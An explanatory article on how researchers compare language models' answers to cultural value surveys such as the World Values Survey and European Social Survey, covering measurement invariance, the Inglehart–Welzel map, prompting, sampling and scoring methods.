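# Measuring whether an AI system's values match those of a cultural population

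## What it means for a model's values to match a population's

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. To find out whose values a model expresses, researchers give it questionnaires that people in many countries have already answered, or economic games in which players divide or contribute money. They then measure how far its answers are from each population's. This matters because one model may advise people in dozens of countries, and much of what they ask has no answer that is right everywhere, such as whether to take a new job or how to handle a conflict with a friend. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), a study of 300,000 conversations with the company's models, acknowledges that any reply to such a question reflects some values. Replies can also influence the people who read them. In an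 experiment by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and others, American Democrats who used a model with a Republican bias became much more likely to take Republican positions, and Republicans who used one with a Democratic bias shifted toward Democratic positions. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) relays this result from The Economist.

In a typical study, a Harvard University team that included the psychologist Mohammad Atari gave ChatGPT questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has been given to people in about 100 countries since 1981. The survey asks, for example, how important leisure time is. The team compared ChatGPT's answers with the national averages of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The answers came closest to those of Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, according to MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values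 does it reflect?*. Newer versions have since replaced the ChatGPT used in that test, but people still conclude from such results that the model "thinks like" a German.

All four countries are WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Psychologists use the term for the populations on which they have done most of their research. Joseph Henrich, senior author on the ChatGPT study, warned in 2010 against drawing conclusions about human nature from such a narrow and unusual part of humanity. Atari therefore advises people who write about AI to say which humans a model resembles instead of calling it "human-like".

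Even the more careful claim, that ChatGPT resembles Germans, skips several steps. Anyone who makes it has to accept that:

- the people interviewed stand for Germany, and Germany for a culture;
- the question means to the model what it meant to the people interviewed;
- the model would give the same answer tomorrow, or with the answer options in another order;
- the nearest country is actually near, and not just less far away than the rest;
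- agreement on these questions carries over to questions nobody put;
- answers on a form indicate what the model will write when someone wants a letter or a piece of advice.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested several of these assumptions in *Randomness, Not Representation*. To test whether agreement on some questions carries over to others, they used Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, such as individualism against collectivism. They clustered 65 countries by all six dimensions, then by every smaller subset, and checked how well the clusters agreed. With only a few dimensions, the agreement was close to chance, since countries that are similar on one dimension can differ on most of the others. This held for both the human data and the answers of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the inference would be weak even if models answered exactly as people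 do.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A developer first trains a model to continue text from an enormous collection, and the outlook of that text influences the model's answers. Talkie, which was trained only on text from before 1931, rates God as extremely important and answers that it is "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". The Economist compared Talkie with 25 current models on questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), in an article excerpted by Why Evolution Is True.

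Further training then turns this text-continuer into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed small Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through both stages, repeatedly asking them 550 value-laden questions and classifying each reply as support, neutral or oppose. Most of the change happened early in fine-tuning. On immigration, a Llama-3 model's probability of giving a neutral reply rose by 0.38 when it learned from real chatbot conversations, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of the training steps. When the same model learned from a synthetic set of task instructions, that probability hardly changed and the model became more supportive. Preference optimisation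 added little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express nearly the same values. It did change the model's values when the researchers built pairs whose values clearly differed.

Training on a mix of two groups' answers can still produce a one-sided model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differ. They trained three small open models on mixtures ranging from only one group's answers to only the other's. When the models answered directly, they favoured the group with more answers in the training data even more heavily than the data did. When they reasoned first, their answers roughly matched the proportions in the data. Some developers also train models towards written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's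 Constitution* describes the values the company intends for its models and plays "a crucial role" in their training, though the company acknowledges that the models' behaviour may depart from it.

After training, a model's answer still depends on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives. The system prompt is the part that sets the model's role before the question. A bank may use it to have the model act as a polite adviser, and a researcher may use it to have the model answer as a farmer in Kenya.

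Chance enters at the last step, when the software draws each next word using the probabilities the model has computed for every candidate. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by raising each probability *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives "agree" 70% and "disagree" 30%. At *T* = 1 it will answer "agree" in 70% of runs, at *T* = 0.5 in about 84%, and as *T* approaches zero in all of them. Consumer products usually run well above zero, but *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) points out that training has already narrowed the range of likely answers, and no temperature setting fully restores it. The effect of chance differs greatly between models. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models each question 20 times at default settings. Claude Opus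 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions it answered, while DeepSeek V4 did so on 15%.

### Default profile, prediction and steerability

The question "whose values does the model have?" covers three separate questions that studies often conflate. A model's default profile is the set of answers it gives when the prompt names no country or identity. Prediction tests the model's knowledge of how people in, say, Egypt would answer. Steerability is how accurately the model reproduces Egyptians' answers when told to answer as one of them. The three can easily differ, even in one person. A Norwegian anthropologist who has spent twenty years in Cairo may predict her neighbours' opinions very well, play one of them rather badly in a rehearsal, and still hold Norwegian opinions herself.

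They come apart in models too: GPT-5.4 moves more than twice as far towards a country's real answers when it predicts them as when it plays a person from there. The figures come from Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, who put 101 WVS questions to four models in versions for 13 combinations of language and country. They scored each prompt by how much it shortened the distance to the human answers,

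gain = *d*(default answer, human answers) − *d*(prompted answer, human answers),

where *d* runs from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 began about 0.34 away. Prediction gained 0.073 and role-play 0.031, so even the better method left most of the distance standing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.019 either way, which means that the gap between predicting and playing is common but no law. That a country's name moves a model only part of the way is a recurring result, according to the literature review in *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026).

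A model can be better at describing a group's opinions than at simulating them. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had models express a group's opinions either by stating percentages for each option or by producing 30 answers in a row as if from 30 members. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to switch options for the model's distribution to match the human one. The version of Claude Opus available at the time scored 0.226 when it stated percentages and 0.325 when it produced answers, not much better than the 0.363 from spreading answers evenly over the options. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that most general-purpose models were better at describing populations than simulating them, but that models built to imitate human behaviour were better at simulating. One of those, Centaur-70B, came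 second at simulating populations and last at describing them.

Which of the three matters depends on the use. A firm that wants to pilot a questionnaire on simulated respondents needs steerability. Someone in Cairo who asks about a family dispute will usually get the model's default profile, since few people tell a chatbot which nationality to assume. Accurate prediction would help that person only if the model used it without being asked. Prediction is also uneven. Atari told MacAndrew that models get the moral values of the United States, Belgium or Germany mostly right but get those of Egypt and Turkey systematically wrong.

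### Value, culture and population

In psychology, a value is a lasting priority that guides what a person does. In research on models, the word implies less. Bhatia and colleagues treat a model's value as the position underlying its replies to questions that call for judgement, and estimate it as the average probability that replies on a topic support, oppose or stay neutral. This definition requires a pattern in the model's output but does not require belief or feeling.

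*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines culture more widely, as the social and institutional environment in which people grow up and act. Under its account, a model matches a culture when its responses across many sensitive situations fit the *distribution* of judgements in the community. Khan and colleagues instead ask whether a model's behaviour reflects *common* beliefs about what is desirable and proper. If 60% of a community hold one view and 40% another, a model that always gives the majority view meets Khan and colleagues' criterion as worded, but not Yao and colleagues'.

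A population, finally, is the set of people from whom a survey draws its sample, which in nearly all these studies means the residents of one country. Wightman and colleagues scored each of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, in 30 countries, by how close the person's answers were to each model's. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. The rest was variation among people in the same country, where the better educated, the richer and the less religious tended to be closer to the models. A statement such as "the model matches Sweden" therefore describes an average over Swedes, some of whom the model matches well and others badly.

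Country still explained at least as much as 15 social characteristics put together, and the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was wider than the gap between any two religious, educational or income groups. Wightman and colleagues connect this to a long dispute among survey researchers. Some hold that values vary much more within countries than between them, while others defend the nation as a powerful cultural unit. Their data suggest that the importance of country depends partly on which questions are asked. When the topical opinions were left out and only 21 items about basic personal values were used, country mattered less for most of the models.

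Models seem to treat a country's name as a blanket assumption about everyone who lives there. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gave two small open models the backgrounds of real European respondents. When the models had only age, birth year and gender, the simulated country averages had no relation to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Further personal detail did not consistently help, and the models recovered almost nothing of individuals' answers. Yao and colleagues try to avoid relying on such a crude label when deciding which people belong to a population. They consider several signs together, including ethnicity, length of residence, language, family background and the identity people claim for themselves.

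Measuring a match between a model's values and a population's doesn't show that the match is desirable, though the usual word for it, "alignment", sounds like approval. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) borrows David Hume's distinction to say that the WVS documents the "is" of human values, not the "ought". Wedgwood and colleagues likewise decline to treat survey answers as a social ideal. A model that fits local expectations may give more usable advice about a wedding or a funeral, but it may also repeat the majority's contempt for a minority. People have to argue separately, in each case, whether a match is desirable, and they can do that better once they know whether the match exists.

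### Reliability and validity

A test needs three properties to establish that a model's values match a population's. One is reliability, which means that a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or trivially rewords it. A bathroom scale that reads 70 kilograms and then 74 a minute later is unreliable. The human data in this comparison are reliable. When Wang randomly split the European respondents into two halves, the country averages of the halves correlated at 0.98. Doubts about reliability therefore mainly concern the model's answers.

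A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. A newly arrived pupil may get the same low mark every time she takes a mathematics test full of long English sentences, and the mark may reflect her English rather than her mathematics. The WVS raises a similar worry because its questions and published results have circulated for decades and have very probably entered the training text. A model's answers could then be close to a country's partly because the model has absorbed that country's published scores.

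External validity means that the result predicts behaviour outside the test. Even questionnaires given to people are limited in this respect. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and found that their abstract value profiles only weakly matched the priorities they set in concrete situations. With people, though, researchers can at least assume some link between answers and conduct. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) gives the example of a man who says that men should do their share of the housework and votes for a party that agrees. A model can give the same answer and then, when asked for a story about a family, write one in which the mother does the housework.

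## The human surveys that supply the comparison

Researchers can compare a model only with people who have answered the same questions, and most studies use the same few questionnaires. These differ in whom they sample and in whether a score describes a person or only a country.

### The main questionnaires

| Instrument | Who answers | When | Items | What a score describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
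| World Values Survey (WVS) | 97,220 adults in 66 countries and territories (wave 7) | since 1981; wave 7 in 2017–2022 | about 290 | a person or a country |
| European Values Study (EVS) | 59,438 adults in 36 countries (wave 5) | since 1981; wave 5 in 2017–2021 | 231 variables shared with the WVS | a person or a country |
| European Social Survey (ESS) | 50,116 people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel (round 11) | every second year since 2002 | 47 on values and opinions in round 11 | a person or a country |
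| Pew Research Center's global surveys | usually about 1,000 adults per country, in a changing list of countries | most years since 2002 | varies by year | the share of a country's adults who chose each answer |
| Hofstede's Values Survey Module | similar groups, such as employees in the same job, in several countries | current version from 2013 | 24 | a country only |
| Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire | anyone a researcher recruits; all ESS respondents take a short version | since 2001 | 40, or 21 in the ESS | a person |

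In 2017 the WVS and the EVS began to divide the work, with the EVS covering Europe and the WVS the rest of the world, though ten countries ran both surveys. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* combines the results, with 156,658 respondents from 92 countries and territories. Researchers who also want earlier data can merge the two programmes' long-run files into the Integrated Values Surveys, which cover 1981 to 2022, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*.

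The ESS covers fewer countries and uses strict random sampling. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) reports that it interviewed 546,954 people in 39 countries over its first eleven rounds. Pew's surveys are closer to opinion polling. Many of their questions are about current affairs, such as confidence in foreign leaders, so the answers can change within a year.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, based his first dimensions of culture on questionnaires that IBM gave its employees around 1970. His current module calculates each of six dimensions from a country's average answers to four questions. For individualism the formula is

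IDV = 35(*m*₄ − *m*₁) + 35(*m*₉ − *m*₆) + *C*,

where the *m*'s are average ratings, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5, of job security (*m*₄), time for personal life (*m*₁), a job that family and friends respect (*m*₉) and interesting work (*m*₆). The researcher chooses the constant *C* so that the scores fall between 0 and 100. Hofstede intended the formula for national averages, and warned against using it to score individuals. Anyone who enters a single model's answers is therefore treating one respondent as a country.

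The Portrait Values Questionnaire, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, scores individuals on ten basic values, including security, tradition and concern for others. Each item describes a fictional person, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents choose one of six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

### How researchers build the cultural map

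Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, both political scientists, designed the cultural map that many studies of language models use. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values and its horizontal axis from survival to self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, list the ten items behind it:

- how happy the respondent is;
- whether most people can be trusted;
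- whether more respect for authority would be a good thing;
- whether the respondent has signed a petition or would do so;
- how important God is in the respondent's life;
- whether homosexuality is justifiable;
- whether abortion is justifiable;
- how proud the respondent is of their nationality;
- a post-materialist index, which is higher for people who put free speech and a say in government above order and stable prices;
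- an autonomy index, which is higher for people who want children to learn independence and determination rather than obedience and religious faith.

Nguyen and Ahmad first averaged each item within each country. They then standardised the averages, so that an item with ten answer options would not outweigh one with three. Next they applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the items on which the countries differ most. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. Finally, they rescaled the two sums to fit the published map:

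*x* = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and *y* = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.

Only 88 countries had data on all ten items. Researchers can place a model on the map by applying the same calculation to its answers.

The axis names are interpretations of what the items have in common. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the horizontal axis as people's independence from kinship obligations in planning their lives. Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* describes it as a scale from pure survival to quality of life, trust and self-realisation. Countries have kept much the same relative positions on the map since the early 1980s, although many have moved towards the secular and self-expressive corner.

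Reducing ten answers to two numbers loses information, however. A country with high trust and few petition-signers may get the same two numbers as one with low trust and many petition-signers. The weights also come from differences between countries, so they don't show whether the ten answers correlate among people within any one country.

### Measurement invariance

A difference between two countries' average answers reflects a difference in values only if the question works in the same way in both. Survey methodologists describe how a question works with an equation:

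*x* = intercept + loading × trait + error.

Here *x* is a person's answer and the trait is whatever the question is meant to measure, such as religiosity. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and the error is whatever is left over. Measurement invariance means that the intercept and the loading are the same in every group.

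Suppose the people of two countries are equally religious, at 4 on some scale, and the loading is 0.5 in both. The intercept is 1 in the first country and 2 in the second, because people in the second consider it rude to sound indifferent to God. The average answer will be 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 in the first country and 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 in the second, so the second will look more religious although it isn't.

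Methodologists distinguish three degrees of invariance. Equal structure (configural invariance) means that the same questions reflect the same trait in each country, even if the loadings differ. This allows researchers to say that the concept exists in both places but not to compare any numbers. If the loadings are also equal (metric invariance), researchers can compare relationships, such as whether religiosity falls more steeply with education in Poland than in Spain. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts (scalar invariance).

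A claim that a model's *values* are closer to Sweden's than to Egypt's compares levels of a trait, so it requires equal intercepts. Equal intercepts are not needed to claim that the model chooses the same *answers* as Swedes, but that claim is much less interesting.

### Do the WVS indices meet the condition?

In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the map's two dimensions, and two newer ones by Welzel, on WVS data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the dimensions were mostly not comparable between countries, except among a few Western post-industrial societies. Sokolov (2018) points out in *The Index of Emancipative Values* that their test covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and that three of those four were represented by one country each.

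Sokolov tested one of the newer measures, a successor to the self-expression axis, on 99 countries. The index combines twelve questions in four groups: autonomy, choice, equality and voice. It failed even the test of equal structure, because in every zone at least one question had a loading that was very weak, statistically insignificant or negative. But using a method that allows small differences between countries, Sokolov found approximately equal loadings and intercepts across all WVS countries for the choice questions, which cover the acceptability of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. Two of these three questions are also among the map's ten items, so comparisons on those two have firmer support than comparisons on the whole map.

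In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Welzel and Inglehart replied that such tests apply the wrong standard. They reject the premise that patterns among individuals take priority over patterns among countries. They argue that their indices capture the values that prevail in a society, and that random errors in individual answers cancel out in a national average. They also argue that the parts of an index don't have to correlate. Bratt illustrates this with alcohol consumption. Researchers can add up the beer, wine and spirits a person drinks even if beer drinkers rarely drink wine.

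Welzel and Inglehart hold that the real test of an index is whether it predicts other things. They report that their indices account for 60% to 80% of the variation in economic development, cultural legacies and institutional performance across some 100 countries. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) complains that critics who insist on internal coherence end up discarding measures with strong "external linkages".

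*Non-Invariance* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) later argued that much of the apparent failure is a mathematical artifact. If almost everyone in a country chooses the lowest option on the homosexuality question, the answers hardly vary, so they can't correlate strongly with anything, and the loading shrinks even if everyone understands the question perfectly.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) answer that statistical methods for ordered answer options can deal with the ends of a scale. They also consider the appeal to prediction circular, because correlating an index with other variables across countries already assumes that the index is comparable. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) stand by the arithmetical explanation and offer a mathematical proof of it.

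The hardest objection to answer is Sokolov's, that averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but not an error that a whole country shares, such as a mistranslated question. In a simulation, shared errors could double the country-level correlation between two items, so some of the strong correlations with external measures may be artefacts. The effect was smaller in the one real case that Sokolov could check, where correcting for measurement error weakened the correlation between choice and willingness to fight for one's country from −0.50 to −0.44.

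Bratt measured how much the dispute matters in practice, using ESS questions on trust. He compared simple national averages with scores that a statistical model had adjusted for unequal loadings and intercepts. Across countries, the two correlated at 0.994 or higher for trust in other people and 0.983 or higher for trust in political institutions, but the simple averages made the results look more certain than they were. The data cover only trust in Europe, so they can't show whether a question about abortion works the same way in Nigeria as in Norway. They still suggest that large differences between countries can be reliable even when the questions fail an invariance test. Small differences in distance, such as whether a model is nearer to Germany or to Britain, deserve much less confidence.

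### Translation, rating habits and age

National teams translate the questionnaires from a common master version. In the ESS, two translators work independently, reviewers reconcile their versions, and the team tests the result before fieldwork. Many WVS teams have a second person translate the text back into English to check it. Neither procedure guarantees that a word like "God" or "authority" has the same connotations everywhere.

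The choice of languages also limits who can answer. In its latest wave, the WVS interviewed Indians only in Hindi and Kenyans only in Swahili, according to GESIS's fieldwork list. The survey method also varied by country. Egyptians were interviewed face to face, Americans answered online or by telephone, and Japanese and Australians returned a form by post. People tend to give more respectable answers to an interviewer than on a form, so part of a difference between Egypt and Japan may come from the method. Invariance tests don't necessarily catch such problems. Bratt studied an ESS round in which nine of the 31 countries switched from interviews to self-completed questionnaires during the pandemic, and concluded that passing an invariance test does not guarantee comparable measurements.

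People also use rating scales differently. Sokolov imagines two countries that approve equally of something, on a scale from 1 to 4. If people in one country favoured the extremes and people in the other avoided them, the first country's average would be close to 4 and the second's close to 3, a gap of about a third of the scale despite their identical opinions. Schwartz usually corrects for this by subtracting each person's average answer across all items, which leaves how highly they rate each item relative to the others. This works for a questionnaire about priorities but not for a single question about abortion.

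The American interviews in the latest completed WVS wave took place in April and May 2017, so a study that compares a 2026 model with "Americans" compares it with Americans of nine years earlier. The eighth WVS wave began in January 2024 and runs until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* gives December 2025 as the start of its new fieldwork.

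### From countries to individuals

Even an accurate national average doesn't show what individuals in that country believe. Inferring facts about individuals from facts about groups is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, even though immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country, because immigrants had settled in states where literacy was already high. Similarly, two attitudes that are correlated across the countries on the cultural map may not be correlated among individuals.

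National averages also hide disagreement. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, examined 31 WVS questions in 14 countries and found that people gave their country's most common answer only about half the time.

The study by Wightman and colleagues at Ghent University, from August 2026, avoids this problem by comparing models with individual respondents. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, answered the ESS questions in English, without a system prompt, and the researchers took each one's most frequent answer. They scored each respondent's agreement with a model on each question as

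*A* = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options,

and averaged over the questions that every model had answered. A person who chose 2 on a five-point scale where the model chose 4 would score 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Because of the divisor, even people at the opposite end of such a scale from the model score 0.2.

Swedes scored 0.09 higher than Bulgarians on average, a little under half a step on a five-point question. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, the lowest-scoring religious groups. People who found it easiest to live on their income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest. Agreement was noticeably higher among people with doctorates than among those with master's degrees. Women and men differed by only 0.01. Some of the religious gap may come from the choice of topics, since several questions concerned gay rights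 and gender equality.

Swedes might be closer to the models only because more of them are educated, well off and secular. To check, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had about the same social mix. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

Country alone explained the least variation between individuals for Mistral Large and the most for Claude Opus 4.6, with the other eight models between 15% and 22%. Adding the 15 social characteristics raised the explained share to between 27.8% for DeepSeek V4 and 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. More than half of the variation was therefore between people with the same country and social position. The study reports the gaps between groups, but not the separate shares of variation explained by education, income or religion. Allowing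 the characteristics to interact improved the predictions only slightly, which suggests that the social divides run in much the same direction across Europe.

Comparing averages across these countries still assumes equal intercepts. The earlier research that Wightman and colleagues cite on the 21 Schwartz items found equal loadings, which support comparisons of relationships but not of averages. Rating habits also affect the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from any respondent's answer, and they had the two highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708. The researchers found that such habits did not explain the main differences between groups. Those differences stayed stable when the researchers allowed for variation in the models' own answers, but the overall scores changed, and they concluded that a model's exact score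 means little by itself.

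## How a model is given a questionnaire and scored

To give a model a questionnaire, researchers choose the questions, write a prompt, obtain an answer, turn it into a number and compare that number with the human data. They have no agreed method for any of these steps. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* (2026) proposes SAIA, a standard procedure in which models would keep answering the same WVS questions, but SAIA is not yet fully operational. Many studies instead adapt one of two datasets from 2023: OpinionQA, which compares models with Americans, or GlobalOpinionQA, which compares them with whole countries.

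### Choosing the questions

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center gave its American panel between 2017 and 2021. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to personal finance, with the answers of the whole panel and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. Poll questions often refer to earlier ones, but a model normally gets each question alone, so the team reworded questions that referred back and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

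*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,203 questions from Pew's global surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the WVS. For each question and country, it gives the share of respondents who chose each option. Most of the questions are about politics or particular countries and regions, so the dataset covers political opinion more than lasting values. Pew also doesn't ask every question in every country, so the scores of two countries may be based on different questions.

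Researchers often narrow the selection further. Meister and colleagues used the 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which countries disagreed most. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, kept only WVS questions on which a person can be clearly for or against something. Contentious questions separate countries better, but they make the countries look further apart than they are on most subjects.

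### Writing the prompt

Durmus and colleagues gave their model the question and a list of lettered options, then started its reply with a sentence ending "my answer would be (", because a letter is by far the most likely continuation after an open bracket. The prompt did not specify who was answering, so the test measured the model's default profile. Santurkar and colleagues also used lettered options and kept them in the survey's order, since a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all" makes less sense when shuffled. Both teams repeated their tests with the options in other orders and found that their main conclusions held.

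Other prompts tell the model that it is human. Nguyen and Ahmad began theirs with "You are a human being" and described the model sometimes as an average person, sometimes as a typical individual and once as a world citizen. They also told it to give only a value. Telling the model it is human discourages it from replying that an AI has no opinions, a reply Durmus and colleagues sometimes got. But a model told to be an average human being may respond with its estimate of world opinion, which is closer to prediction than to a default profile, even though the prompt names no country.

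### Three ways of obtaining an answer

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 51% to "agree" and 49% to "disagree" on a question. A researcher who reads these probabilities directly will record 51 and 49. One who asks the question 20 times may get 12 "agree" and 8 "disagree". One who asks at temperature zero will get "agree" however often they repeat the question.

Reading the probabilities is the method of both OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The software reports the logarithm ℓ of the probability that each option's letter comes next, and Santurkar and colleagues converted these into shares with

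*p*ᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the options except refusal. A single query gives the whole response distribution without sampling error. However, the formula conceals how likely the model was to choose any option at all. If "A" has a probability of 3% and "B" of 1%, and the remaining 96% belongs to sentences that begin some other way, the formula gives 75% and 25%. Santurkar and colleagues checked for this and found that the options together received at least 30% on average.

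The method also depends on which probabilities the developer makes available. At the time, OpenAI's service returned probabilities for the 100 most likely next words and AI21 Labs' for only the top ten, so the team had to estimate the probability of any missing option. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI returned only 20 by 2025. When a model reasons before it answers, the option probabilities also depend on the reasoning it has just written, which can differ from one run to the next.

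Sampling works with any model because it needs only the answers. If the model replies with a bare letter at temperature 1, the share of runs that choose each option approaches that option's probability as the number of runs grows. The standard error of a share *p* after *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so an option with a true probability of 70% has an error of about 10 percentage points after 20 runs. That is accurate enough to find the model's usual answer but not to compare how often it gives the less common ones.

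Getting an answer at temperature zero takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but the answer shows only the model's most likely option. A model that gives an option a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% produce the same answer, although a trivial change of wording could easily change the first model's answer and hardly affect the second's. Studies also mix settings. Nguyen and Ahmad ran their open models at temperature zero for most tests and the commercial ones at the developers' default settings.

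Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods using 32 million simulated answers from ten open models, which played real respondents to American and German political surveys. Reading the probabilities of the first word did badly, especially with small models. The most accurate method overall used software to restrict the model's output to the answer options in a fixed format. For votes in the 2017 German election, this raised the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.24 compared with first-word probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero instead of the default made no clear difference. The simulated answers could be checked against those of real people. A model's default profile has no such counterpart, so the best method for simulating voters isn't necessarily the best for finding out a model's own leanings. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving models questionnaires,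 includes the same families of methods, which makes it easier to check whether a result depends on the method.

### Asking the model for percentages

Researchers can also ask a model to state what percentage of a group would choose each option. Meister and colleagues told models the odds of heads for a simulated coin, and the models' next-word probabilities were still far from those odds. The models came much closer when they stated percentages or wrote out 30 tosses. With real opinions, GPT-4's option probabilities had an error of 0.550, much worse than spreading the answers evenly over the options. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) relies on stated percentages for this reason.

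Stated percentages reflect the information a model has about a group, but its own answers may differ. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two in Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B, asking each model to answer for the populations in the WVS. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to choose. A model can therefore score well on its stated percentages even when it would choose different answers.

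Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models and three sets of surveys, this average agreed with the model's most likely answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for stated percentages alone. However, the error against human opinion rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. The average is a reasonable compromise for simulating a group, but the model's own answers are still the relevant evidence for a default profile.

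### Why a model's spread is not disagreement

Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. It gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose that option. The model's figure is the chance of that answer in a single random draw, so it isn't directly comparable to the human figures, which are shares of people.

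Most of the Russians in the survey would presumably give the same answer if asked again the next day, so the 83% comes from differences between people with fairly settled views. A model's repeated answers, however, all come from one system, and a researcher can narrow their spread by lowering the temperature without changing what the model has learned.

People's answers to different questions are correlated. Someone who thinks abortion is never justifiable is more likely than others to say that God is very important. If a researcher asks a model each question many times, always in a separate conversation, its fourteenth answer about abortion is unrelated to its fourteenth answer about God. The model could match a country's distribution of answers on every question without producing one set of answers that a real citizen might give. Asking all the questions in one conversation would restore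 some of these correlations, but earlier answers would then influence later ones.

Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026), in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, point out that asking a model more often gives a more exact estimate of that model's distribution, whereas interviewing more people gives a more exact estimate of the population. This affects how to read significance tests, because ten questionnaires completed by one model are not a sample of ten people. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), for example, had Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each complete a version of Schwartz's questionnaire ten times, and compared the results with those of 53,472 people in 49 nations.

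*Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*, also from 2024, compared the value scores of four models with the median of people from 49 countries, using the test statistic

*t* = (model's mean − human median) / (*s* / √*n*).

When the data are repeated runs of one model, *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *n* is the number of runs. A researcher can then make almost any difference significant by running the model more times, and a perfectly consistent model would have an infinite *t* for any difference, however small. The test can show that a difference did not come from chance in the model's output, but not that it is large compared with the differences between people.

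Comparing the two distributions is useful for some purposes. If a million people ask a model the same question and its answers split 70–30, about 700,000 of them will get one answer and 300,000 the other. Someone who worries that chatbots will make a country's opinions more uniform might want that split to resemble the country's own, and someone testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents certainly wants it to. Taking the model's usual answer and seeing which people share it, as Wightman and colleagues did, is a simpler way to find out whose values the model expresses by default.

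### Free-text answers and refusals

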